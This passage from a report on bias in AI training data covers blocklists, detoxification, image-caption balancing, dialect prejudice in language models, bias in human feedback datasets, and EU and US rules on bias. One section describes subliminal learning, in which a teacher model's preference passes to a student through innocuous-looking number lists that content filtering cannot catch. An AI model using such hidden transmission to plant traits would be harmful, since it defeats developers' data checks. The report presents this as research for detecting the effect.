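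The blocklist deleted much text that it was not meant to catch. In a sample of 100,000 deleted documents, only 31% belonged to largely sexual clusters. Other clusters were about medicine, science, law or politics. The blocklist was more likely to delete documents that mentioned a sexual orientation than those that mentioned a race or ethnicity. Dodge and colleagues read a sample of 50 deleted documents and judged 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" to be non-offensive or non-sexual. They recommend against using blocklists on web text, partly because the same word can be a slur from one speaker and harmless from another.

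A trained classifier can use more of the context, but it learns from people's judgements of what is toxic. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, tested four ways of making GPT-2, an early language model, less toxic. One was to train it further on comments that people had labelled non-toxic. The others used such labels to train a second model, which steered GPT-2's output or chose among several outputs.

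All four methods reduced toxicity, but they also made the models worse at handling harmless text. Xu and colleagues measured this by perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. With one steering method, perplexity rose by a factor of 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English and by a factor of 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities. GPT-2's perplexity was originally about three times as high on African American English as on white-aligned English, and it became almost 400 times as high under the strongest setting of another method.

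Xu and colleagues trace this to spurious features in the toxicity data. Annotators who don't know African American English often misjudge it as toxic, and many toxic comments mention the minorities they attack. The dialect and mentions of minorities therefore both predict the label "toxic", so a method that suppresses toxicity suppresses them too.

These figures come from an old corpus and an old model, and current systems may do better. But the same fault can arise in any filter that uses similar word lists or labels.

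### A trait passed on through lists of numbers

A filter can also miss a trait that leaves no readable trace in the text. Cloud and colleagues reported such an effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They told one model, the teacher, that it loved cats and had it continue lists of random numbers. They kept only answers that consisted entirely of three-digit numbers and separators. Then they fine-tuned a second model, the student, by training it further on 10,000 of these answers. The student became more likely to name cats as its favourite animal, although these answers never mentioned cats.

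The effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues found it with LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on to the model, but it was weak or absent if the add-on was too small or too large. It disappeared when they fine-tuned the whole model. It also depended on the instructions that come before a question. One student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when these instructions were the same as in training and in 12.9% when there were none, compared with 8.9% before training. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works. A developer who trains on another model's output therefore cannot rely on filtering by content alone and needs to test the finished student, using the instructions it will have in practice. (Nief and colleagues tested preferences for animals, trees and bands, so their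 experiments don't show whether a social prejudice would pass in the same way.)

### Balancing images and captions

In *CLIP the Bias*, Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested how much balancing the data by gender helps. They trained more than 150 CLIP models, which match images with text, each on a billion image-caption pairs. The paper distinguishes representation bias, where one gender appears too often, from association bias, where gender predicts something else, such as occupation.

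Their method gives each pair a weight q between 0 and 1, which is the chance of keeping it. Let s be 1 if the pair shows a man and 0 if it shows a woman, let y be 1 if it shows a certain occupation, such as pilot, and let π be the desired share of men. The weights must approximately satisfy two conditions:

average of q(s − π) = 0

average of q(s − π)y = 0

If π is ½, then s − π is ½ for a man and −½ for a woman. The first condition gives men and women the same total weight, and the second does the same among pilots. Together, they make pilots equally common among the men and the women in the data. Demographic parity requires the same relation in a model's predictions. Unlike Kamiran and Calders's reweighing, the method can handle many overlapping attributes and occupations at once. It kept about 90% of the pairs.

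In a second version, the researchers also removed the correlation between gender and a list of proxies that a language model had suggested, such as "computer" and "briefcase". They reasoned that a model might still associate pilots with men because cockpits look like machines and other captions link machines with men.

Balancing the data reduced both biases. To measure representation bias, the researchers had the models choose between "man" and "woman" for general images that mostly showed no people. A model's average preference for one word depended heavily on the data it trained on last, even if this was only the final 10%. Fine-tuning an existing model on balanced data can therefore correct this bias. Association bias changed more slowly and depended on how much of the training used balanced data, whether the balanced data came first or last. Including the proxies reduced representation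 bias further but made association bias worse, probably because the method could not satisfy so many conditions at once.

A larger test used SigLIP, a newer relative of CLIP, and 10 billion image-text pairs selected for quality. The model received one picture of a man and one of a woman and had to pick the person with a given occupation. For the occupation with the widest gap, the table shows the difference, in percentage points, between how often the model picked the man and how often it picked the woman.

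| Test images | Without balancing | With balancing |
|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 38.8 | 29.9 |
| UTKFace | 38.2 | 33.7 |
| MIAP | 28.4 | 20.5 |

A gap of 29.9 points means the model picked one gender about 65% of the time. Between 72% and 88% of the original gap remained, even though the balancing targeted this association. The balanced data in this test included the proxies, which may have weakened the effect. The partial reduction is consistent with the audit of LAION-400M described earlier, in which counts from the training data predicted only part of the models' gender bias.

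Balancing had a mixed effect on quality. Because it removed many pairs that showed people, the CLIP models became better at classifying images, where most tests contain few people, but worse at matching captions to everyday photographs, which often show people. With SigLIP and the higher-quality data, every measure improved slightly. Accuracy at classifying ImageNet pictures without extra training, for example, rose from 77.0% to 77.5%.

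Alabdulmohsin and colleagues conclude that balancing the training data is useful but not enough to make a model fair in use. They also leave open which attributes matter and which associations are acceptable.

### Prejudice against a dialect

The clearest evidence that correcting a named bias can leave an unnamed one concerns dialect. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, tested 12 versions of five language models: GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Their method has three steps:

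1. Take a tweet in African American English and a version in standard American English with the same meaning. One such pair begins "I be so happy" and "I am so happy".
2. Put each version into an unfinished sentence about its author, such as "a person who says … tends to be".
3. Compare how likely the model is to continue each sentence with words such as "lazy" or "intelligent".

Hofmann and colleagues used 2,019 pairs of texts, each pair expressing the same meaning in two dialects. None of the texts mentions race, so any difference in a model's responses must come from the dialect. They also tested unrelated tweets in the two dialects, which is less controlled but more realistic, because what people write about also varies with dialect. The results were similar overall.

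They then asked the models about African Americans directly. The adjectives that GPT-4 associated most strongly with African Americans were all positive, including "intelligent" and "brilliant". Those it associated with the dialect were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". Across the models, the stereotypes about speakers of the dialect were more negative than any that experiments had recorded among Americans since 1933.

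In hypothetical decisions, the models also matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs, such as cook or guard instead of professor or economist. In an imaginary trial where the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant, they gave a guilty verdict in 68.7% of cases when the tweet was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. When the researchers stated that the defendant had committed murder, the models gave a death sentence instead of life imprisonment in 27.7% of cases with African American English and 22.8% with standard English. Further tests with Appalachian English and garbled text indicated that a general bias against dialects or errors could not explain the stereotypes.

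Developers had already tried to correct racial bias, partly through training on human feedback, which teaches a model to favour the answers people prefer. Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which had no such training, with its successor GPT-3.5. The scores below rate the five strongest adjectives from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive).

| | GPT-3, no human feedback | GPT-3.5, human feedback |
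|---|---|---|
| Asked about African Americans | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| Given text in the dialect | −1.15 | −1.03 |

(For the first score, the table follows the preprint, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024). The journal version omits the minus sign, but the reported test statistic fits only the negative figure.)

The named bias, overt stereotypes, improved by 1.27 points, while the unnamed one improved by 0.12, which could be chance. The comparison used only nine prompts, and the published averages and spreads are compatible with an improvement of up to about 0.6 points in the unnamed bias. That is still less than half of the change in overt stereotypes. The two models may also differ in ways other than human feedback.

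Larger models processed the dialect better and showed less prejudice when asked about African Americans, but they showed more prejudice against speakers of the dialect. C4's blocklist did not keep the prejudice out, since T5 was trained on C4 and still associated the dialect with "dirty", "ignorant" and "stupid".

Hofmann and colleagues suggest that this happened because developers look for open racism when they filter data, collect feedback and test models. Common feedback datasets contained no examples that would teach a model to treat speakers of both dialects equally. In the terms used earlier, developers had specified race as the attribute but measured it only through explicit mentions, so they missed dialect, which is a proxy for race.

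Later studies apply the same idea to other tasks and newer models. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) has models rate the people who wrote matched tweets, one at a time or together. As its title states, the bias is stronger when a model compares the two versions directly. This matters for hiring, where a system may rank applicants against each other instead of scoring each separately. *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (2026) tests Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.2 and Phi-4 Mini on tasks such as assigning an occupation or judging trustworthiness. It uses only 15 pairs of texts, so it covers much less of the dialect's variety than the original study.

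### When treating groups alike is the error

The dialect test counts any difference between the two versions as a fault, which is reasonable when the versions mean the same thing. But some questions have different correct answers for different groups. For example, a synagogue in the United States may restrict its search for an executive director to Reform Jews, and a shop that bans headwear may have to make an exception for a hijab but not for a baseball cap.

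Wang and colleagues wrote eight sets of 2,000 questions to test whether models recognise such cases. In each set, half the questions call for treating two groups differently and half for treating them the same. They calculate two scores:

difference awareness = A / 1,000

contextual awareness = A / (A + W)

A is the number of the 1,000 questions calling for a difference where the model picks the right group. W is the number of the 1,000 questions calling for equal treatment where it wrongly picks either group. If a model picks the right group 600 times and wrongly picks a group 200 times, its difference awareness is 600/1,000 = 0.6 and its contextual awareness is 600/(600 + 200) = 0.75. A model that always answers "no difference" has a difference awareness of zero.

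Wang and colleagues reviewed 37 earlier tests and found that 32 reward identical treatment, so a model that treats all groups the same would do very well on most of them. In late 2024 they tested ten models. Gemma-2 9B and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 out of 1 on two popular earlier tests, but seldom scored above 0.75 on the new questions. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness.

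Wang and colleagues also tried four published prompts that tell a model to avoid bias, on three of the larger models. Difference awareness fell in nearly every case. After being told to be fair, for instance, a model that had correctly said that women were overrepresented in an occupation would say that neither sex was. Prompts that encouraged models to notice differences led them to distinguish between groups even when they should not have.

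Four of the eight sets are about facts, such as law or employment statistics, and the other four depend on values. One of the value-based sets tests which groups deserve extra efforts to increase their numbers in an occupation. Someone who opposes affirmative action would reject the answers marked correct in this set. Wang and colleagues advise users to choose the sets that suit their purpose and values. The factual sets are therefore the stronger evidence that telling a model to be unbiased can make its answers wrong, although the prompts reduced accuracy more on the other sets.

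### Bias in human feedback

Human feedback is itself a dataset, and it can contain biases that nobody intended. A typical record consists of a prompt, two answers and a note of which answer a person preferred. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) turns such records into written principles that people can inspect for bias. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, present a more recent tool, called WIMHF, that also looks for patterns without a list of suspects:

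1. It converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and subtracts one answer's list from the other's.
2. A small network, called a sparse autoencoder, learns to describe these differences with 32 features, of which only about four apply to any one pair.
3. A language model examines five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes it in words, such as "uses emojis". The tool keeps the description only if it matches the feature on other pairs.
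4. A regression estimates how each feature affects people's choices.

The regression is:

P(first answer preferred) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

Here z is the strength of the feature, ℓ is the difference in length between the answers, and σ, as before, turns the sum into a probability. Including ℓ keeps the tool from attributing a preference for long answers to something else. A large positive or negative β means that the feature strongly predicts people's choices, but it does not prove that the feature causes them.

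Movva and colleagues applied WIMHF to seven datasets and found conflicting preferences. In LMArena, where users vote on chatbots' answers, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, more than any other feature. Many of these refusals were correct responses to harmful requests. In HH-RLHF, another widely used dataset, going along with a violent or illegal request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 14 points. Developers commonly combine the two datasets, which trains a model on contradictory signals.

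In a dataset called Community Alignment, annotators were 34 points less likely to choose answers that emphasised environmental sustainability. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability had little to do with what people had asked. Indifference to the environment seems a less likely explanation, since 75% of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. A model trained on these choices might still learn to avoid the topic when it is relevant.

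Researchers who know which records carry a pattern can correct them. Movva and colleagues reversed the recorded preference in up to 1,000 LMArena records where people had most clearly favoured an unsafe answer over a refusal. They then trained a reward model, which learns to score answers as the annotators would. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (random guessing would score 25%), and its other abilities did not measurably change.

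WIMHF's descriptions are reasonably reliable but incomplete. In one dataset where some annotators had explained their choices, 60.4% of the explanations matched at least one feature that WIMHF found in the same pair, compared with 33.3% for features picked at random. The features captured about two thirds of a reward model's advantage over guessing. The analysis excludes questions with an objectively correct answer, such as mathematics and coding problems.

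People still have to decide which patterns are faults. WIMHF reported the dislike of refusals in the same form as a liking for headings and bullet points. Movva and colleagues judged the dislike of refusals unsafe and reversed it. They judged formatting harmless enough to adapt to each user's taste, but thought adapting political content could create echo chambers. Someone who thinks chatbots refuse too often might have kept more of the original votes.

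WIMHF can also find only differences between the two answers in a pair. If both answers to every prompt share a prejudice, WIMHF can't detect it from people's choices. Dialect prejudice is especially easy to miss because it appears when the same request, written in two dialects, gets different answers. Each record in these datasets compares two answers to a single request.

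## Who decides which bias counts

A correction method needs a specified bias, and in practice legislators, regulators and standards bodies supply parts of that specification. The table compares four official texts: Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act (2024); the four-fifths guideline for hiring, which US agencies issued in 1978; a July 2025 US executive order covering AI that federal agencies buy; and a metric from *Data Solutions (DATA); Development and identification of Data Quality Metrics* (2026), a technical report by ETSI, a European standards organisation.

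| Text | Attribute and groups | Required relation | Trusted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 10 | Those in EU discrimination law, among others | None stated | The developer's choice, with its assumptions documented |
| Four-fifths guideline | Sex, race and ethnic group | Each group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's | Records of who applied and who was selected |
| Executive order | None named | Answers are truthful and ideologically neutral | Not stated |
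| ETSI's metric | The user's choice | The protected group's rate of good outcomes is at least 80% of the reference group's | The dataset's own labels |

Only the four-fifths guideline fills every column, and the main agency that applied it voted in December 2026 to withdraw it.

### Article 10 of the AI Act

Article 10 of the EU AI Act applies to "high-risk" systems trained on data, including software that selects job applicants or scores people's credit. Their datasets must be relevant, "sufficiently representative, and to the best extent possible, free of errors" (quoted in Davenport, 2025, *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*). Developers must also examine the data for biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination (text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya).

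Article 10 refers to unlawful discrimination, so it covers attributes protected by other laws. In employment, EU directives cover sex, racial or ethnic origin, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation. But Article 10 does not specify a statistical criterion or a tolerance, so the developer of a hiring model could aim for demographic parity or equalised odds.

Developers must also state their assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent". In this report's hiring example, they would have to state whether "hired" stands for an applicant's ability or only for a manager's decision. The article does not prescribe either answer.

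A single criterion for bias would suit some uses badly, which is a reason for the EU's rules to leave the choice open. But two developers could then examine the same data, reach opposite conclusions and both comply. Technical standards may narrow the choice, but they are late, which is one reason the EU has postponed the rules.

### Recording ethnicity to check for ethnic bias

EU data protection law gives extra protection to "special categories" of personal data, such as ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not on the list, so a firm can compare men with women under the ordinary rules, but it needs a special legal basis to compare ethnic groups.

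The AI Act originally gave that legal basis only to developers of high-risk systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026. It moved the legal basis to a new Article 4a and extended it to organisations that use high-risk systems and to developers and users of all other AI systems and models. The regulation gives the example of tools that score applications for public permits, where bias could keep some groups from using public services.

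Article 4a allows this processing only where it is strictly necessary for finding and correcting bias, and sets six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
- Technical measures limit reuse of the data and protect privacy.
- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents that access.
- No other party receives or sees the data.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends.
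- Its records explain why the processing was strictly necessary and why other data would not do.

Some of these conditions make checking harder. A firm that corrects its model and then deletes its applicants' ethnicity data cannot later tell whether the gap has returned unless it collects the data again. The ban on sharing the data also makes it difficult to use an outside auditor.

The European Commission had proposed requiring only that the processing be necessary. The EU's data protection bodies recommended in January 2026 that the test remain "strictly necessary", the National Law Review reports, and legislators restored that wording, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). A looser test would let more organisations look for bias, but a leaked list of people's ethnicity or religion can seriously harm the people the check was meant to protect.

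Organisations can already use this permission, but the duty to examine data for bias starts later. The Digital Omnibus moved the start date for uses such as hiring and credit from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Ordinary discrimination law already applies to the decisions these systems influence.

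### The four-fifths guideline

Title VII, the employment section of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, recognises two kinds of discrimination. As the National Law Review explains, disparate treatment is intentional discrimination, while disparate impact occurs when an apparently neutral practice harms a protected group more than others, whatever the employer intended.

The four-fifths guideline is a rough test for disparate impact. In the hiring example, the firm hired 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, so the ratio is:

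30% / 50% = 0.60

This is below 0.8, so it counts as evidence of disparate impact under the guideline. To pass while hiring the same number of men, the firm would have to hire 40 women. That would still leave a gap of 10 percentage points, so the guideline is a loose form of demographic parity.

The ratio can mislead. If a firm's first screening accepts 98% of men and 90% of women, the ratio is 0.92 and the firm passes the test, although it rejects women five times as often as men. If a small firm hires 5 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women, the ratio is also 0.60, but chance alone often produces a gap of that size.

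Even when the ratio is low, the employer can show that its selection procedure is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. If only 30 of the women could do the job, the firm might defend its decisions with evidence that its procedure measures ability, but this should be much harder if managers turned away capable women. The ratio therefore determines who has to explain a gap, and the explanation requires evidence from outside the table of applicants.

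### The federal retreat from disparate impact

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" (quoted in McGuireWoods, 2025). That December the Justice Department removed it from its rules for organisations that receive federal money, without public consultation, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program. The Transportation Department announced a similar change in June 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *USDOT Rescinds ‘Disparate Impact’ Civil Rights Regulation* (2026).

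The Justice Department then turned to employment. In an opinion of 9 June 2026, it said that the rules of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, are unconstitutional where they allow liability for effects without regard to the employer's likely intent (HR Law Watch, *Disparate impact theory faces further federal scrutiny*, 2026).

On 8 December 2026 the EEOC voted 2–1 to rescind its 1978 selection guidelines, including the four-fifths rule, according to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*. The National Law Review describes an earlier agency plan under which the change was projected to take effect in January 2027 and would not affect how other agencies apply the guidelines.

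The EEOC also voted 2–1 that day to stop requiring companies to report their workers' race and sex (Hsu, *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule*, 2026). The agency had used these reports for six decades to look for signs of discrimination. The requirement covered tens of thousands of companies (Associated Press, *US civil rights agency drops 60-year-old requirement*, 2026). In the same year, the EU made it easier to record ethnicity for bias checks.

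Disparate impact remains unlawful under Title VII because an agency cannot repeal a statute. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Eliminates Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI. What’s Next?* adds that state and local laws still apply, and that unequal effects can be evidence of intentional discrimination.

Supporters of the changes argue that disparate-impact liability treats unequal results as proof of wrongdoing even where everyone had the same opportunity. They say it pushes employers to hire by race or sex to avoid lawsuits, which is itself discrimination. Opponents say that neutral-looking rules can exclude people unfairly and that intent is hard to prove. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) reports that former agency leaders called the Justice Department's opinion a risk to employers. An employer that stops checking for unequal results can still lose a private lawsuit.

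The two approaches rest on different assumptions about how the same gap arose. Under disparate-impact law, the firm must show that its decisions were sound, while under a rule based on intent, the rejected applicant must show that they were not. The firm usually holds the relevant records, which is a reason to require proof from it first. However, validating a selection procedure can be expensive, and a firm may find it cheaper to hire to meet the ratio, as supporters of the changes fear. Intent is especially hard to show when a firm uses a model, because the model may reject women through proxies that nobody chose for that purpose.

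### Unbiased as truthful and neutral

The executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, uses a different idea of bias. It sets two principles for the large language models that federal agencies buy. "Truth-seeking" means a model answers factual questions truthfully, puts accuracy and objectivity first, and acknowledges uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means it does not slant its answers towards ideological dogmas, and the order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to write both principles into their contracts.

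Supporters point to an example from the order, an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures. The tests by Wang and colleagues also lend them some support, because prompts telling models to avoid bias made their answers about law and employment statistics less accurate. Critics object that the order takes a side by naming one set of ideas as dogma, and that officials could use it to punish developers whose models give unwelcome answers.

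Truth-seeking works best for questions with factual answers, such as how many Fortune 500 companies women ran in 2018. It gives little guidance when a user asks for a story about a chief executive, because the character can be a man or a woman. The order can also conflict with the methods described earlier. Swapping gendered words until surgeons in the training text are equally often men and women removes a bias by the standard of demographic parity but may introduce one by the order's standard.

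### ETSI's data-quality metrics

ETSI's report defines 18 metrics for datasets, including completeness and confidentiality. It recommends that its definitions become a formal specification, but the report itself is not binding. Two of the metrics have "bias" in their names, and CADE's *ETSI publishes framework to measure data quality for AI and digital systems* groups a third, label quality, with them.

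Measurement bias is the average difference between recorded and true values:

mean bias = (1/n) × Σ (observed value − expected value)

The user must supply the expected values. In ETSI's example, a network of automated air-quality sensors reads 0.62 micrograms per cubic metre lower on average than professionally calibrated ones. Label quality is the share of labels that match an expert's, so it also needs an outside reference.

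Representation bias compares how often two groups get a favourable outcome:

ratio = rate for the protected group / rate for the reference group

A ratio below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths guideline, counts as a warning. Despite its name, the metric does not measure whether a group has enough records. A dataset with 10,000 men and ten women would score a perfect 1 if both groups had the same rate of good outcomes.

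ETSI tried the metrics on simulated data from aircraft engines and on Census Income, the dataset that Kamiran and Calders used. For the engines, it measured the bias of one engine's temperature readings against the average of all 100 engines and found a difference of 2.5 units. If every sensor had read too high by the same amount, this test would not have detected the error.

In the census data, 30.6% of men and 10.9% of women had high incomes, a ratio of 0.36. ETSI calls this a clear indicator of a social fairness issue, but the ratio does not show whether any label is wrong. ETSI checked the labels of only 153 of the 32,561 people, all of whom had capital gains that alone exceeded $50,000. Those labels were all correct, but that is little evidence about the rest. ETSI acknowledges that checking accuracy properly would require a source such as tax records.

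The trial also found that comparing groups can conflict with privacy. An auditor needs columns such as age, race, sex and native country, but those four together were enough to single out some individuals. *18 ways to check whether data can be trusted for AI* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the group behind the metrics has built a free tool that scores any dataset on all 18. ETSI is more cautious in its own conclusion, describing data quality assessment as "not a mechanical process but a context-aware discipline", which depends on information from outside the dataset.

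### What disclosure leaves out

Transparency laws instead let outsiders judge a dataset. Since January 2026, California has required developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data, and the EU requires a "sufficiently detailed summary". Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that such laws reveal what a dataset contains but not why its makers included it.

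Orr gives the example of web crawlers, the programs that collect pages for training. Developers don't disclose how their crawlers decide which pages to visit first, and earlier research found that these decisions can favour older, well-linked, English-language sources from institutions. A list of sources would not show that someone had made this choice, or that an alternative existed. Orr adds that documentation tends to present a messy series of decisions afterwards as an orderly plan, which makes the decisions harder to contest.

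Current disclosures do not even describe the datasets' contents well. OpenAI's disclosure lists broad types of data, such as public internet sources, licensed datasets and synthetic data, but readers cannot use it to compare how the data might affect different groups. Developers have reasons to disclose little, including copyright lawsuits. The AI company xAI argues that California's law forces it to reveal trade secrets and violates its freedom of speech. A federal court rejected its challenge in March 2026, and xAI is appealing.

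Access to a dataset's contents can expose a choice, though Orr is right that the contents alone do not explain it. Dodge and colleagues could measure how unevenly C4's blocklist treated different dialects because they had an unfiltered version to compare. Neither a summary of C4's sources nor a published reason for the blocklist would have revealed that effect, so outsiders need access to the data as well as the reasons for filtering it.

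### Asking the public

If experts cannot agree on a criterion, the people affected could choose one. Researchers have tested what members of the public prefer, with inconsistent results.

In *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019) showed online participants the predictions of two algorithms and asked which was more discriminatory. They chose each new pair based on the participant's earlier answers, to find the fairness criterion that best matched those answers. Demographic parity matched most closely for predicting both crime and skin cancer, even when the researchers explained the other criteria.

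In *An Empirical Study on the Perceived Fairness of Realistic, Imperfect Machine Learning Models*, Harrison, Hanson and colleagues (2020) asked each of 502 online workers to compare two models for deciding on bail. One model equalised a property across racial groups but left another unequal, and the second model did the reverse. The properties were accuracy, false positive rates, outcomes and whether the model considered race. Participants tended to prefer equal false positive rates to equal accuracy, but on every trade-off a substantial minority strongly preferred the less popular model.

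Neither study gives a developer a criterion to adopt. People's answers depend partly on which options they see, and the respondents were paid online workers, not the defendants whom a bail model affects. A majority can also favour a rule that harms a minority.

In *WeBuildAI*, Lee and colleagues (2019) worked with people who had a direct stake in the result. Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff of a food-donation service each built a model of their own priorities, and these models then voted on where donations should go. Participants felt the models represented their views, and the resulting algorithm distributed food more fairly. Voting let the service act without full agreement, although distributing food is less contentious than deciding who goes to jail.

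### Writing a specification

Whoever makes the choice can write it down in a form that others can check and dispute. This is how the firm in the hiring example might do so:

| Part | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Attribute | Sex, as applicants report it |
| Groups | Women and men who applied in the past five years, also compared within each ethnic group |
| Criterion | The shares of capable women and capable men that the model rejects differ by at most 5 percentage points |
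| Trusted data | A skills test that every applicant takes, marked by people who do not know the applicant's name or sex |
| Reasons | Why the firm chose this criterion over equal hiring rates, whom it consulted and who disagreed |
| Review | In 12 months, or sooner if the job or the law changes |

The trusted data must cover rejected applicants too. The firm would have sales figures only for people it had hired, so it could not use them to tell how many capable women it had turned away. The test also needs checking, since it may measure skills the job does not require.

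The firm needs enough records to test its criterion. If the model rejects about 20% of capable applicants, and the records cover 50 capable men and 30 capable women, chance alone would typically shift the measured gap by about 9 percentage points. The firm then could not reliably tell whether the gap was within a tolerance of 5 points. With about 500 capable applicants of each sex, the typical shift would be about 2.5 points. Comparisons within ethnic groups would need similar numbers in each group and, in the EU, would also have to meet the conditions of Article 4a.

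Written reasons let a rejected applicant or a regulator challenge the choice of criterion as well as the calculation. A review date matters because even accurate records become outdated. If the colleges that had unfairly rejected women began admitting them on equal terms, the share of capable women among applicants would rise, and the firm's old records would understate that share.
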